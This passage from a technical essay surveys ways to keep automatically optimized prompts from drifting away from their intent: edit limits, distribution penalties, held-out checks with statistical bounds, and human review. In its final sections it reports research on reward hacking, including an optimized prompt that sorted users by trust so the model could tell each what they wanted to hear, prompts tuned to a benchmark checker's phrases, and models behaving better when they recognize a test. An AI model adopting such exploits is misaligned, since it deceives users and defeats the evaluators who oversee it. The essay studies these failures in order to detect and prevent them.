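Edit limits are better suited to preventing sudden, large losses. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports such a loss in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps a collection of lessons and rewrites all of it as it works. The loss occurred on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the collection held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the collection to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without any lessons. Even a generous limit on change per step would have rejected that rewrite.

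ACE avoids rewriting its whole collection of lessons. It stores each lesson as a separate item, with an identifier and a count of how often the item helped or did harm. One model attempts tasks, another draws lessons from the attempts, and a third writes new items. Ordinary code then adds these to the list, so existing items normally keep their wording.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by running ACE with and without its itemized updates. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent completed 63.7% of AppWorld's standard test tasks before any adaptation, 67.3% after ACE without itemized updates, and 76.2% after ACE with them. Most of the gain therefore depended on keeping what the model had already written. With GEPA's prompt, the agent completed 64.9% of the same tasks.

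These figures measure task accuracy, so they don't show whether untested rules would survive. Itemizing also preserves bad lessons as well as good ones. In a stress test on labeling financial documents, Zhang and colleagues deliberately had the model that draws lessons produce harmful ones. Accuracy was 70.7% without ACE and 78.3% with ACE and no harmful lessons. It fell to 76.1% when the model produced harmful lessons at every fifth step, and to 66.7% when it did so at every step. A moderate number of bad lessons therefore lowered average accuracy only slightly, but a single broken rule might not be noticeable in an average. On the refund desk, an item such as "Tell eligible customers that their refund is on its way" could contradict the ban while both remained in the prompt.

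ACE's cleanup step could also remove an important exception as a duplicate of the rule it modifies. The step finds duplicates by comparing embeddings, which often place a rule and its negation close together. Zhang and colleagues mention contradiction detection as a possible addition.

### Limits on change in meaning

Some optimizers are designed to stay faithful to the original prompt. *POaaS* tidies users' prompts before a small model answers them. It limits how far the wording may move, caps the new prompt's length relative to the original's, and returns a prompt unchanged if it already looks well written. The last rule gives up some possible gains to avoid harmful edits, and it is the only one of the three that guarantees no change in meaning.

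*Sem-DPO* uses the embedding distance described earlier as a penalty when training a model to rewrite image prompts. Training on preferences alone can yield attractive images of something the user didn't ask for, and the penalty should help when a rewrite changes the subject of the picture. It helps less with a request such as "no people," because embeddings handle negation poorly.

*RiOT* compares prompts sentence by sentence. It keeps a sentence from the old prompt if the new prompt has a similar enough sentence, and it adds new sentences that resemble nothing in the old prompt. Embeddings are poor at detecting negation, which could help in this case. If a rewrite deleted "Do not" from the refund ban, the two versions would probably count as similar, so RiOT would keep the original and discard the reversed version. But if the rewrite dropped the ban entirely, the old sentence might have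 no match and disappear.

In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, a model instead examines the examples that the current prompt gets right, works out which parts of the prompt were responsible, and marks those parts to keep or strengthen. This protects the parts that raise the score. The refund ban would get little protection, because it rarely causes a customer to mark a chat as solved.

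The rubric in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) suggests a better way to measure distance between prompts. A judge checks whether the optimized prompt has removed or contradicted a style, object or attribute that the initial prompt specified. Compatible additions don't count as drift. For quantities and relations between objects, only a contradiction counts, so the optimized prompt may leave out "three" but may not change it to "five."

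The entailment test described earlier could supply such a distance for a list of requirements. Let $V(p)$ be the number of requirements that a candidate $p$ no longer implies, and let the optimizer maximize $\hat{J}(p)-\lambda V(p)$. The clarifying rewrite has $V=0$ and the promising rewrite has $V=1$, so the clarifying rewrite scores higher whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 7 points. Since the shop banned early promises outright, a hard limit of $V=0$ would suit it better than any penalty. The penalty ranks the two rewrites correctly because it doesn't depend on how much text changed. But an optimizer that tries many candidates will tend to find wordings that the test misclassifies.

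High similarity doesn't ensure safe behavior either. *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (2025) searched for innocent-looking prompts that led models into risky behavior. The prompts it found had an embedding similarity above 0.88 to the harmless originals.

### Small steps that add up

A limit also needs a fixed point to measure from.

| Method | What it restricts | Measured from | Purpose |
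|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Words changed | Prompt at the start of the step | Better search |
| Tang and colleagues | Words changed | Current prompt | Stable search |
| *SkillOpt* | Number of edits | Current skill | Continuity, keeping useful rules |
| *DUET* | Runs of changed text | Current prompt or skill | Smaller revisions |
| *RiOT* | Which sentences carry over | Parent prompt | Less semantic drift |
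| *POaaS* | Wording and length | User's prompt | Preserving intent |
| *Sem-DPO* | Embedding distance | User's prompt | Preserving meaning |

The methods that revise a prompt over many steps all measure change from a recent version, so small changes can accumulate. Suppose a prompt stays the same length and each of 20 steps changes 5% of its words, the most allowed. If every step changes different words, none of the seed's words remain in the last version. If each step changes words at random, about 64% of the seed's words are replaced, since $1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$. Shrinking the limit from 5% to 1% along a cosine curve lowers the maximum share of words replaced from 100% to about 60%.

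A prompt's cosine distance from the seed can exceed the sum of the distances between successive versions. A cosine similarity of 0.99 between two versions corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. Eleven such steps in the same direction would turn the embedding nearly 90 degrees from the seed's, reducing their similarity to about zero, even though the individual cosine distances add up to only 0.11. This is a worst case, since real rewrites are unlikely to keep moving in one direction.

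Measuring from the seed stops the accumulation. With a total limit of 20%, the optimizer could use up its allowance in four steps. After that, it could only rework words it had already changed or restore original ones. *SAHOO* applies this to a system's responses, comparing each one with the first.

However, the seed prompt is not always a good baseline for measuring edits. A tight limit on changes from the seed would have ruled out the pages of useful rules that GEPA wrote for its privacy benchmark. Measuring from the latest approved version avoids this, and the limit resets only after a person has reviewed the changes.

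Neither anchor prevents a change to a single important word. The refund prompt has 27 words, so a 5% limit allows one word to change per step. The first step could delete "not", leaving "Do promise a refund before a person approves it," and the edit would pass under either measure.

### Penalties on behavior

The team could penalize changes in the model's replies instead of in the prompt. Companies already do something similar when they train a model's weights on human preferences. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 penalize the KL divergence between the replies of the model in training and those of a reference model.

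Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out when such a penalty protects the true goal. They observe that people usually choose a score because it tracks what they want under ordinary behavior. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. When they optimized self-driving cars for average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic but left the cars on the ramps stuck.

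Their result can be restated for prompts. Take the replies under the reference prompt $p_0$, and rescale the true reward and the score so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 over those replies. Call the results $z$ and $\hat{z}$. If their correlation is $r>0$, then

$$\hat{z}=r\,z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;u,$$

where $u$ is the part of the score that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Under a new prompt $p$, the average of $u$ may rise, so that the score goes up with no real improvement. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this rise to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

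$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid p,x)}\!\left[\frac{q(y\mid p,x)}{q(y\mid p_0,x)}\right]-1$$

measures how far the distribution of replies has moved. Rearranging gives the bound

$$\frac{J(p)-J(p_0)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{\hat{J}(p)-\hat{J}(p_0)}{\sigma_{\hat{R}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\,\right],$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\hat{R}}$ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the score under the reference prompt. If the bracket is positive, the new prompt serves the task better than the old one. Maximizing it amounts to penalizing $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda=\sigma_{\hat{R}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a score that tracks the intent poorly needs a stronger penalty.

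The theorem holds for any change in behavior, so it doesn't matter that a prompt optimizer edits text instead of weights. Its other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The team has to know $r$, and the inputs must come from the same distribution under both prompts. Every reply that the new prompt can produce must also be possible under the old one. Language models usually give almost any reply some probability, but if the new prompt produces a reply that was nearly impossible under the old one, $\chi^2$ becomes enormous and the bound useless.

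The refund desk shows how demanding the bound is. Assume $r=0.7$ and treat each chat as one reply. The score's standard deviation under the seed is $\sqrt{0.61\times0.39}\approx0.49$, so the promising rewrite's 13-point gain is 0.27 standard deviations. The rise in early promises from 3% to 38% alone gives

$$\chi^2=\frac{(0.38-0.03)^2}{0.03\times0.97}\approx4.2,$$

and $\sqrt{0.51\times4.2}\approx1.5$, which is far more than 0.27. The bound rightly gives this rewrite no guarantee.

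The clarifying rewrite gets no guarantee either. Its gain is only 0.12 standard deviations, so $\chi^2$ would have to stay below about 0.03. A harmless change, such as the assistant naming the relevant rule in 59% of chats instead of 50%, would be enough to reach that limit. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a prompt has drifted, and a strict penalty of this kind would block most useful rewrites.

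Laidlaw and colleagues prefer $\chi^2$ to KL divergence because it rises much faster when a behavior was very rare before. The changes in replies considered earlier illustrate the difference:

| Change in the replies | KL divergence, averaging over the new prompt's replies | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden promises rise from 0.01% to 10% | 0.60 | 100 |
| Forbidden promises rise from 1% to 10% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
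| Friendly greetings rise from 50% to 95% | 0.49 | 0.81 |

A $\chi^2$ penalty would strongly discourage a kind of reply that the old prompt almost never produced. But if early promises already occur in 1% of chats, it penalizes their spread no more than extra friendliness. Wahi reaches the related conclusion that distance limits how far the score and the true reward can diverge, but can't show which of two optimization methods is more exposed to this divergence, because that also depends on where the score's errors lie.

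KL and $\chi^2$ penalties both prevented a large drop in true reward when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model. They used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the score. Without a penalty, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. It rose to 16.8 with KL and 16.9 with $\chi^2$. These results are for each penalty at its best strength, which a team would have trouble finding without access to the true reward.

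Penalizing changes in individual decisions worked less well when decisions had lasting effects. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the score rewarded saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy in its doses, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the doses produced a policy no better than the one it started from, while penalizing changes in the whole distribution of patient states and doses produced one that came close to a policy trained on the true reward. For a prompt that governs long conversations, this would mean comparing whole conversations instead of single replies, since a slightly more encouraging first answer can change what the customer asks next.

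None of these experiments involved a prompt optimizer. To try the method, a shop would first have to estimate $r$ by having people judge the seed prompt's chats against its intent. Only 3 in 100 of these chats contain an early promise, so the other 97 would largely determine the estimate. The score could therefore look trustworthy even though it rewards the behavior the shop most wants to prevent.

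## What can held-out behavioral checks catch?

A team that knows which behavior it wants to prevent can test for it directly instead of limiting changes to the prompt in general. A held-out check runs a candidate prompt on cases the optimizer never sees and counts how often the replies break a specified requirement.

### From intent to test cases

The team starts by listing its requirements, including any that the seed prompt leaves out. For each one, it writes cases in which breaking the requirement would probably raise the score. The refund desk might begin with these:

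| Requirement | Case that puts it in conflict with the score | Reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do not promise a refund before a person approves it | A customer who meets every condition demands a yes or no | "Yes, you'll get your money back." |
| Answer from the policy | A customer says that a friend got a refund after the deadline | "We can make an exception for you too." |
| Say so if the policy does not cover a case | A customer asks about a gift bought with store credit, which the policy doesn't mention | A confident answer with an invented rule |
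| Do not offer money to stop a bank dispute (missing from the seed) | A customer threatens to dispute the charge | "I can refund half if you withdraw the dispute." |

The team then runs the seed prompt on these cases to get a baseline violation rate for each requirement, and rejects any candidate that does worse.

The test is more sensitive when it uses only chats where the conflict arises. Suppose customers ask whether their money is coming in 40 of the 100 trial chats, and all the early promises occur in those 40. The rewrite that makes these promises then breaks the ban in 38 of the 40 chats, or 95%, compared with 38% of all chats.

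Ordinary validation data instead applies the same score to new examples, which reveals whether a prompt was just lucky or memorized its examples. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) shows how badly a reused validation set can mislead. In a stress test with made-up labels, some candidate prompts contained up to eight validation examples. Prompts that reused more of them had inflated validation accuracy and did poorly on fresh examples. But more customer ratings would not expose the promising rewrite described earlier.

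A check can also show that an optimized prompt still meets a requirement that the optimization never tested. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, the optimizers saw only questions that the supplied text could answer, so the score never rewarded the model for admitting that it lacked information. The test added 150 questions without the paragraphs that supported the answers. When outputs had enough room to finish, the model declined to answer 88% to 90% of these questions under the optimized prompts, compared with 89% under the initial prompt.

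### How often models meet unstated requirements

Yang and colleagues tested whether model outputs meet requirements that the prompt omits. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travelers and writing product descriptions. About 42% came from analyzing errors in model outputs, 35% from existing prompts and 23% from brainstorming with a language model. Each test prompt stated 10 of a task's requirements and omitted the other 10, rotated so that every requirement was stated equally often. A script or a model judge checked the outputs against all 20.

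Omitting a requirement from the prompt lowered compliance by 22.6 percentage points on average, but in 41.1% of cases the models still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about weather that could disrupt a trip. Of the three models, the reasoning model o3-mini had the highest share, at 44.7%.

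Compliance with unstated requirements also depended on the rest of the prompt. Its standard deviation across prompts was 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. An optimizer can therefore break an unstated requirement by editing unrelated text.

Changing the model had a similar effect. Compliance fell in 22.9% of the comparisons between versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3. Compliance with unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the share for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A team should therefore rerun its checks after every model update, even if the prompt hasn't changed.

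Writing down every requirement does not guarantee that a model will follow them all. The models met requirements 98.7% of the time when a prompt stated one. When a prompt stated 19, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. The instruction-following tests described earlier show that newer models handle long lists much better, so these losses are probably smaller today.

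### Finding requirements in old prompts

A prompt's history is another source of requirements, because people often add a sentence after seeing a bad reply. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this history to write checks automatically. It compares each version of a prompt with the one before, then has GPT-4 infer the requirement each change implies and write a test for it in code. Some tests count words or search for phrases, while others ask a language model a yes-or-no question. The system also examines older versions, since developers sometimes delete an instruction to save money while still expecting the behavior.

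In a prompt's edit history, a sentence that a person added is evidence of intent, but an optimizer may have added one only because it raised the score. If SPADE processed the rewrite that promises refunds, it could therefore produce a check that every eligible customer is told their refund is on its way.

The generated checks also need filtering. Shankar and colleagues tested SPADE on nine sets of about 75 outputs, most of which they had labeled good or bad themselves. In a system that suggested outfits, 67 checks each wrongly flagged no more than 25% of the good outputs, but together they flagged 88% of them. Even very accurate checks can add up in this way. If 67 independent checks each wrongly flagged 3% of good outputs, at least one of them would flag

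$$1-0.97^{67}\approx 87\%$$

of the good outputs.

SPADE therefore chooses the checks as a set. It looks for a small set that catches at least 60% of the bad outputs and flags at most 25% of the good ones, and it tries to avoid dropping a check that could catch a different kind of failure. Across the nine systems, this left about 14% fewer checks than filtering them individually and reduced false alarms by about 21%. For the outfit system, false alarms fell from 88% to 22%, but the share of bad outputs caught fell from 97% to 62%. A team that cares about one serious violation should keep the check for it separate from this selection process.

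### Using requirements during the search

Requirements can also guide the optimizer. Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with prompts that stated 19 requirements. When they scored an existing optimizer, COPRO, on average compliance across all 20 requirements, compliance rose by 5.8 points over the original prompts. It rose by about 2.2 points when COPRO's score was a general rating of how well outputs followed the prompt. A second optimizer, which searched for the best subset of requirements to state, raised compliance by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, largely by omitting requirements that the model met anyway. But their results suggest that compliance with the omitted requirements is most at risk when the model is updated.

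In *DSPy Assertions*, Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023) built checks into the program that runs the model. When a reply fails a check, the program prompts the model again with the failed reply and an error message. If every retry fails, a hard check stops the program, while a soft check logs a warning and lets it continue. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, soft checks raised the share of quiz questions in valid JSON from 37.6% to 98.8%. On the refund desk, a hard check could stop an early promise before it reached the customer, which no test of the prompt alone can do.

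The same checks can help an optimizer choose worked examples for the prompt. Singhvi and colleagues tried this on a task that asked for short, engaging posts that were faithful to a source:

| Method | Overall quality | Engaging | Faithful to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 30.5 | 32.2 | 79.0 |
| Optimization without checks | 32.8 | 2.0 | 65.6 |
| Optimization with checks | 42.9 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
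| Optimization with checks, plus retries | 45.0 | 85.0 | 68.0 |

Optimization without checks slightly raised overall quality, but it almost eliminated engaging posts and made posts less faithful. Someone who looked only at overall quality would have called it an improvement. Adding checks reversed most of these losses, but adding retries reduced faithfulness again. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that some checks conflict, so fixing one failure can cause another.

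Another approach is to make each requirement part of the score. *Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) maximizes a weighted sum of task performance and security, where security depends on how the model responds to harmful requests. Its optimizer improves prompts for one objective until the gains stop, then switches to the other, and finally combines the best candidates. On a spelling task, an optimizer for performance alone reached 72.0% on the task and 40.7% on security. With equal weights, the top prompt from *Survival of the Safest* scored 61.0% and 93.3%, and its fifth-ranked prompt scored 69.0% and 79.3%. The security objective was unnecessary on sentiment classification, where PromptBreeder, which optimized only performance, matched the top *Survival of the Safest* prompt on both measures.

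A weighted sum lets gains on one objective offset losses on another. If the refund desk scored prompts by solved chats and chats without an early promise, the clarifying rewrite would beat the one that makes early promises whenever the ban carried more than about 16% of the weight. But even with equal weights, each extra solved chat would make up for one more early promise, so a weighted sum doesn't suit an outright ban.

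Newer methods set a limit for each requirement. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, maximize the task reward $R(p)$ while requiring each cost $C_i(p)$ to stay at or below a limit $\tau_i$. Their optimizer ranks candidates by

$$R(p)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,\big(C_i(p)-\tau_i\big).$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ rises when the best current candidates exceed limit $i$ and falls when they are below it. Each requirement can have its own test inputs, so a shop could measure solved chats on ordinary traffic and early promises on the conflict cases. Dong and colleagues tested three kinds of agent work with two models each. Some version of their method met every limit in all six combinations, while each method with fixed weights or Pareto selection did so in at most one. They acknowledge that meeting the limits on test cases doesn't guarantee meeting them in use.

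Once a check guides the search, it is no longer held out, and the optimizer can learn to satisfy its particular cases. The team then needs other cases for the final decision.

### Rejecting candidates after the search

*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* tests a filter that reruns each optimizer's top three prompts and rejects any that break even one requirement more often, on balance, than the initial prompt. On multi-step questions, the filter rejected all 21 optimized candidates, which removed the violations but also the entire gain in accuracy. On a simpler question-answering task, it lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 72–78% to 50–61%. It prevented very little damage there, since the unfiltered prompts were hardly worse than the initial prompt on any requirement they could have damaged.

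The rule was too sensitive to chance. In three runs, the initial prompt failed the filter when compared with its own earlier results. If two prompts each break a requirement in 3% of chats, and a team tests each on a separate set of 100 chats, the second will show more violations than the first about 42% of the time. With four such requirements that vary independently, a rule against any increase would reject an equally good prompt about 88% of the time. Running both prompts on the same inputs reduces this noise, as does testing more cases. The team can also allow a small margin, or set a fixed ceiling for each requirement instead of comparing counts.

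A second method built the check into the search by scoring any output that violated a requirement as zero. With GEPA, the share of outputs that strictly followed the JSON format rose from 19% to 74%, but accuracy fell by 6 points. With TextGrad, the share rose from 64% to 78%, and accuracy fell by 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt every time. That prompt broke the format rule in more than 90% of its outputs and so scored close to zero, but the study did not establish why MIPROv2 did not adopt a better one. Measuring the initial prompt's violation rates before optimizing would have exposed this problem. If the initial prompt breaks a rule almost every time, the team should fix the rule or the way it counts violations before optimizing.

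### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a candidate makes no early promise in 100 independent test chats. If its true violation rate were $v$, the probability of this result would be $(1-v)^{100}$. Setting that to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

$$v=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 2.95\%.$$

A perfect result on 100 chats is therefore compatible with a true rate of 3 early promises per 100 chats. For larger samples, the highest violation rate compatible with a perfect result is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a violation. The cases must be independent, so ten rewordings of each of ten chats provide much less evidence than 100 different chats.

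The upper bound is higher when violations occur. The seed prompt made 3 early promises in 100 chats, which gives an upper bound of about 7.6%. With a bound that high, the shop can learn almost nothing from the one-violation difference between the seed and the clarifying rewrite, which made 2.

Testing many candidates weakens the evidence further. Suppose an optimizer produces 50 candidates that each break the ban in 3% of chats, and each one gets its own 100 chats. A candidate passes without a violation with probability $0.97^{100}\approx 4.8\%$. The expected number of clean passes is $50\times0.048\approx2.4$, and the probability of at least one is

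$$1-(1-0.97^{100})^{50}\approx 91\%.$$

The shop would probably find a prompt with a perfect record even though none of the 50 was better than the seed. If all the candidates faced the same 100 chats, the expected number of perfect records would still be 2.4, but similar prompts would tend to pass or fail together, so the chance of at least one perfect record would usually be lower.

The team can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the 50 candidates, which allows 0.1% for each. A clean record on 100 chats then shows only that a prompt's violation rate is below 6.7%, and showing that it is below 3% takes 227 clean chats. Alternatively, the team can choose one finalist by any method and test it on 99 fresh chats. If the finalist fails, the team needs new chats to test another prompt.

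Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, apply the correction to prompts that tell a model which messages to block as attacks. They run GEPA on several random samples of the training data to get a pool of candidates, then count the attacks each one misses on held-out cases. They use these counts to compute an upper bound on each prompt's rate of missed attacks, adjusted for the size of the pool. Among the prompts whose bound falls below a chosen limit, the method selects the one that lets through the most harmless messages. If no prompt qualifies, it returns nothing. On four datasets, the selected prompts consistently stayed within the limit in further tests. The guarantee assumes that future attacks resemble the held-out ones, which is optimistic when attackers can adapt.

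### What a pass or fail result reveals

A held-out set can lose its value even if nobody sees its contents. Suppose an optimizer receives only a pass or fail result for each candidate prompt. If a prompt fails but passes with one extra sentence, that sentence must have helped on these particular cases. After many such comparisons, the optimizer can assemble a prompt that suits the held-out set without being better in general.

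In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect with random data. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and a label unrelated to any of them. No classifier can be expected to predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. They kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, so the held-out set provided only a yes or no for each feature. A classifier built from 500 of those features scored over 63% on the held-out set.

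Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the team can learn from the held-out set. For a prompt, it would compare the violation rate on the development cases with the rate on the held-out cases. If the rates are close, the team learns only the development rate. If they differ by more than a threshold, the team gets the held-out rate plus random noise, and the method deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the method returns no more results. In the experiment with random data, this kept the classifier from overfitting to the held-out set.

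The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than most teams have. For 50 candidates, a budget of five corrections, and rates accurate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, it requires about 25 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the theorem's constants for direct use, and their own experiment used looser settings.

Their second method, SparseValidate, is more useful for a small team. It returns only yes or no and limits how many times the less common answer can occur. The guarantee comes from counting the possible histories of answers, since the optimizer can adapt to the held-out cases only through those answers. We can apply the same reasoning to the refund desk. Suppose a prompt passes only if it has no violations, and the shop wants 95% confidence that no prompt with a violation rate above 3% will pass. The number of held-out cases it needs depends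 on how much the optimizer learns:

| How the shop uses the held-out cases | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Tests one prompt | 99 |
| Tests up to 50 prompts and stops at the first pass | 227 |
| Tests up to 50 prompts and stops at the second pass | 334 |
| Tests 50 prompts and returns every result to the optimizer | 1,237 |

Stopping at the first pass requires no more statistical correction than testing 50 prompts chosen in advance. Until then, the optimizer receives only "fail" results, so its next proposal can't depend on what the cases contain. If the search continues after a pass, the number of possible sequences of passes and fails grows quickly. The last row allows for an optimizer that makes the best possible use of every result, which a real one is unlikely to do.

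Requiring a perfect record also rejects good prompts. A prompt with a true violation rate of 0.5% would pass all 227 cases only about a third of the time. Allowing a few violations would reject fewer good prompts, but the shop would then need more cases to support the same claim.

Jawad and colleagues use a related method when their optimizer learns from earlier test results. The method first estimates the rate of missed attacks on the training data and checks the held-out set only if that estimate is low enough. This check either confirms the training estimate or returns a rounded correction, which uses up part of a budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter alternative that returns only yes or no. The paper also notes that the number of bad proposals the reusable holdout can handle is at most proportional to the square of the held-out set's size.

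### Failures that checks can miss

A team is less likely to miss requirements if it draws on several sources, because different sources uncover different requirements. In Yang and colleagues' collection, 40% of all requirements were conditional, but only about 14% of those taken from existing prompts were, so a team that relied only on its existing prompt would miss many special cases. It could also use error analysis, brainstorming and old versions of the prompt. Behavioral distance, described earlier, can help reveal requirements that are still missing.

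Checks can miss a violation that occurs only in rare situations, even if the requirement is on the list. Suppose one customer in 500 threatens a bank dispute, and the new prompt always responds by offering money. A random sample of 100 chats has an 82% chance of including no such customer. The team would need about 1,500 random chats for a 95% chance of seeing one. Testing the prompt on 100 different chats written to include the threat would expose the problem immediately. To estimate how often the violation will occur in practice, the team can multiply the violation rate in those chats by the share of real customers who make the threat.

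An unreliable grader can make a good prompt look bad or a bad one look good. If it catches a share $s$ of real violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable replies, it will report a violation rate of

$$s\,v+f\,(1-v)$$

when the true rate is $v$. With $s=0.8$, $f=0.02$ and a true rate of 3%, the reported rate is about 4.3%. If the same grader flags nothing in 100 chats, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3.7% instead of 2.95%, because some violations may have escaped it. Yang and colleagues' model judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time, which is good enough to detect a drop of 20 points but too coarse to establish that a violation rate is below 3%.

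Checks written in code are more consistent than a model judge but can be too literal. When Shankar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a check that replies avoided unrelated ideas, some versions only searched for phrases such as "unrelated." *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which studies prompt optimization on GEPA's privacy benchmark, points out that searching for exact strings misses private details that are paraphrased or can be inferred.

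People can estimate $s$ and $f$ by labeling a sample of replies that contains enough violations. The sample should include replies from the optimized prompt, since a judge that catches 80% of the seed prompt's early promises may catch far fewer of the optimized prompt's. Using a different grader for the final check also makes it less likely that the same blind spot affects both the search and the decision.

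A model might also behave better when it recognizes a test. If invented customers write in tidy paragraphs and state exactly one problem, the assistant could follow the ban with them and break it with real ones. More cases of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The team can instead build its cases from real chats, changing only the details that create the conflict, and compare violation rates on natural and artificial versions of the same request. It can also try the new prompt on a small share of live traffic, with a person approving each reply before the customer sees it. If the assistant drafts early promises more often in live traffic than in comparable test chats, the tests underestimate how often it breaks the ban, whether or not the model recognized them as tests.

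## What can people find by reviewing an evolved prompt?

A person who reads the optimized prompt can notice instructions that held-out checks miss because those checks test only the requirements someone thought to list. If the refund desk's new prompt includes "Offer regular customers store credit before they ask," the manager will probably spot it within a minute, even though no test covers store credit.

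### What to show the reviewer

A team can show a reviewer the final prompt, a comparison with the seed, the optimizer's reasons for its edits, or pairs of replies to the same customer under the old and new prompts. At the refund desk, each would expose a different part of the problem:

| Material | Drift it reveals | Drift it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Final prompt | A new instruction to confirm refunds | The missing ban, unless the reviewer remembers it |
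| Comparison with the seed | The missing ban | A ban that is still there but no longer works |
| Optimizer's reasons | An edit meant to satisfy customers who wanted a definite answer | Side effects that the rewriting model never considered |
| Paired replies | "Your refund is on its way," where the old reply mentioned a review | Promises in situations outside the sample |

The final prompt alone is weak evidence that the task is intact, because even the promising rewrite sounds like good customer service. Comparing the prompt with the seed is enough when the prompt is 27 words long. But when GEPA turns two sentences into several pages, a line-by-line comparison marks almost everything as new. The team can instead match each requirement in the seed to the sentence that now carries it. In the promising rewrite, the reviewer would find no sentence that carries the ban.

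To show reviewers the reason for each edit, the team has to save it during the search. With GEPA, the team can store the case records behind each edit. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes an optimizer whose records would be more useful. It finds a group of errors with shared features, adds similar cases that the prompt handled well, and asks a model for a targeted edit. A reviewer could then see that an edit came from chats in which eligible customers complained about vague answers. But the reviewer would learn only why the model proposed the edit. The optimizer kept the edit because the score rose, and the score may have risen for a different reason.

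Reviewing paired replies works well for finding common failures. The promising rewrite made early promises in 38 of 100 chats, so ten randomly chosen pairs would include at least one more than 99% of the time. If a prompt made early promises in only 3 of 100 chats, ten random pairs would include one 27% of the time. The team can improve those odds by using the conflict cases from its held-out checks, or the pairs whose replies differ most.

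### Strategies that an optimizer writes down

The main argument for reading prompts is that an optimizer can change the model's behavior only through text. So a person can read a few pages and find a strategy they would otherwise have to infer from many outputs.

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimized an agent's system prompt on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, then to 195 after a second phase. Many of the additions were lessons labeled with the names of particular benchmark tasks, with file paths and error messages. One listed the phrases that the benchmark's automatic checker looks for in the output. Anyone who read the prompt could see that these lines might not help with new tasks, even though a rising score could look like general improvement.

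Biddulph and Carroll tested the argument more systematically in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They built three tasks with reward functions that a model could exploit. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint toward a wrong answer, and the reward favored following the hint. In another, simulated users described mistaken or speculative beliefs, and the reward favored agreeing with users who had a history of trusting AI advice uncritically. The third task was to build chains of linked words, such as "rock," "roll" and "dice," and then criticize the result. A model graded the work after reading the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the reward.

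Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA, the only prompt optimizer in their experiment, with reinforcement learning. They checked whether GEPA's optimized prompts described the exploit, and whether the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in the reasoning they wrote before answering. A significant majority of the GEPA prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit. In all three tasks, trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates mentioned the exploit less consistently.

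One prompt from the task with mistaken beliefs explicitly told the model to search the user's history and sort the person into "The Skeptic" or "The Believer." The model was then to tell skeptics that their suspicion was a delusion and believers that it was objectively true. In their reasoning, the trained models very rarely mentioned users' level of trust.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions and keep the rest. Exploitation became less common and performance on the intended task generally improved, though the reward GEPA had optimized fell. A shop could repair its rewritten prompt the same way, by restoring the ban and keeping any useful additions.

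The comparison favors prompts somewhat, because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose tasks in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it. That choice doesn't weaken the finding that most of the exploitative prompts were readable.

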